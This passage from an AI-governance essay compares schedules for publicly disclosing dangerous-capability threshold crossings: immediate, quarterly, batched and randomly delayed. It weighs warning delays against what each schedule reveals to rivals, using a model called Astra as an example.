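Quarterly reporting thus delays warnings to the public by more than six weeks on average and barely hides the developer's speed. Yearly reporting hides much more, but the average delay is half a year, which is a long time to wait for a warning about a dangerous model. Even this protection weakens as more crossings are announced, because the error from the schedule stays the same while the time between the first and last crossing gets longer.

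### Choosing a schedule

A developer can also publish results in batches, or wait a random time before each announcement. In the table, the assumed batch contains results in three domains that arrive two months apart, and the developer publishes them together when the third is ready. The assumed random delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to 91 days.

| Schedule | What it hides | Average delay |
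|---|---|---|
| At once | Nothing about the date | None |
| Fixed quarterly dates | The day within the quarter | 46 days |
| Batch of three results | The order of the results and the time between them | 2 months |
| Random delay | The exact date, about as well as quarterly reporting | 46 days |

**Announcing at once** gives the most warning, but the developer has to speak before it finishes testing. If later tests had shown that Astra was well below Critical, OpenAI would have had to withdraw a warning that had already alarmed people. After several such false alarms, readers would learn to ignore the next warning. A developer can limit the damage by saying when it expects to have a firmer answer.

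Fixed dates make silence easier to interpret, because the developer has to state on each date whether it has crossed another line. But if reports are quarterly, a developer that wants to avoid a "yes" can gain three months by scheduling the decisive test for the day after the deadline. It may also try to move the deadline. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) includes a case on *moving the goalposts* and finds that a sender can do this in small steps, even with no power to commit. A developer might similarly keep an audience waiting by postponing its report one week at a time, even if that audience would object to a skipped quarter.

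Fixed dates also work badly for urgent news. If a developer discovers a serious danger early in the quarter, it must either withhold the news until the next scheduled date or break its schedule. Breaking the schedule is clearly better for the public, but it tells rivals exactly when the developer got its most important results.

**Batches** hide which domain advanced first, but not how much the developer achieved overall. A rival still sees three crossings since the last batch, and can guess that the final result had only just come in, because otherwise the developer would have published sooner. The first result to arrive waits longest, four months in the example, and it may be the most dangerous of the three. An evaluator that works with several developers could instead publish their results on a common date, which would hide which developer was first.

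**Random delays** stop a developer from planning its tests around a known deadline, but outsiders can't tell a random delay from one the developer chose for convenience. The developer could solve this by letting an outside evaluator draw the delay and hold the statement until it ends. Random delays can also put statements in the wrong order. If two statements 25 days apart each had a random delay of up to 91 days, the second would come out first about a quarter of the time. A warning that OpenAI could not rule out Critical might then have appeared after the confirmation.

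A developer can combine these schedules by telling a government about dangerous crossings immediately and reporting to the public every quarter. California's law already sets a quarterly schedule for confidential summaries, but that is too slow for urgent notice. Private notice also doesn't reach most of the companies whose systems a model like Astra could attack. For cyber capabilities in particular, hiding the date of a crossing from rivals for six weeks also hides it from the people who have to fix the flaws.
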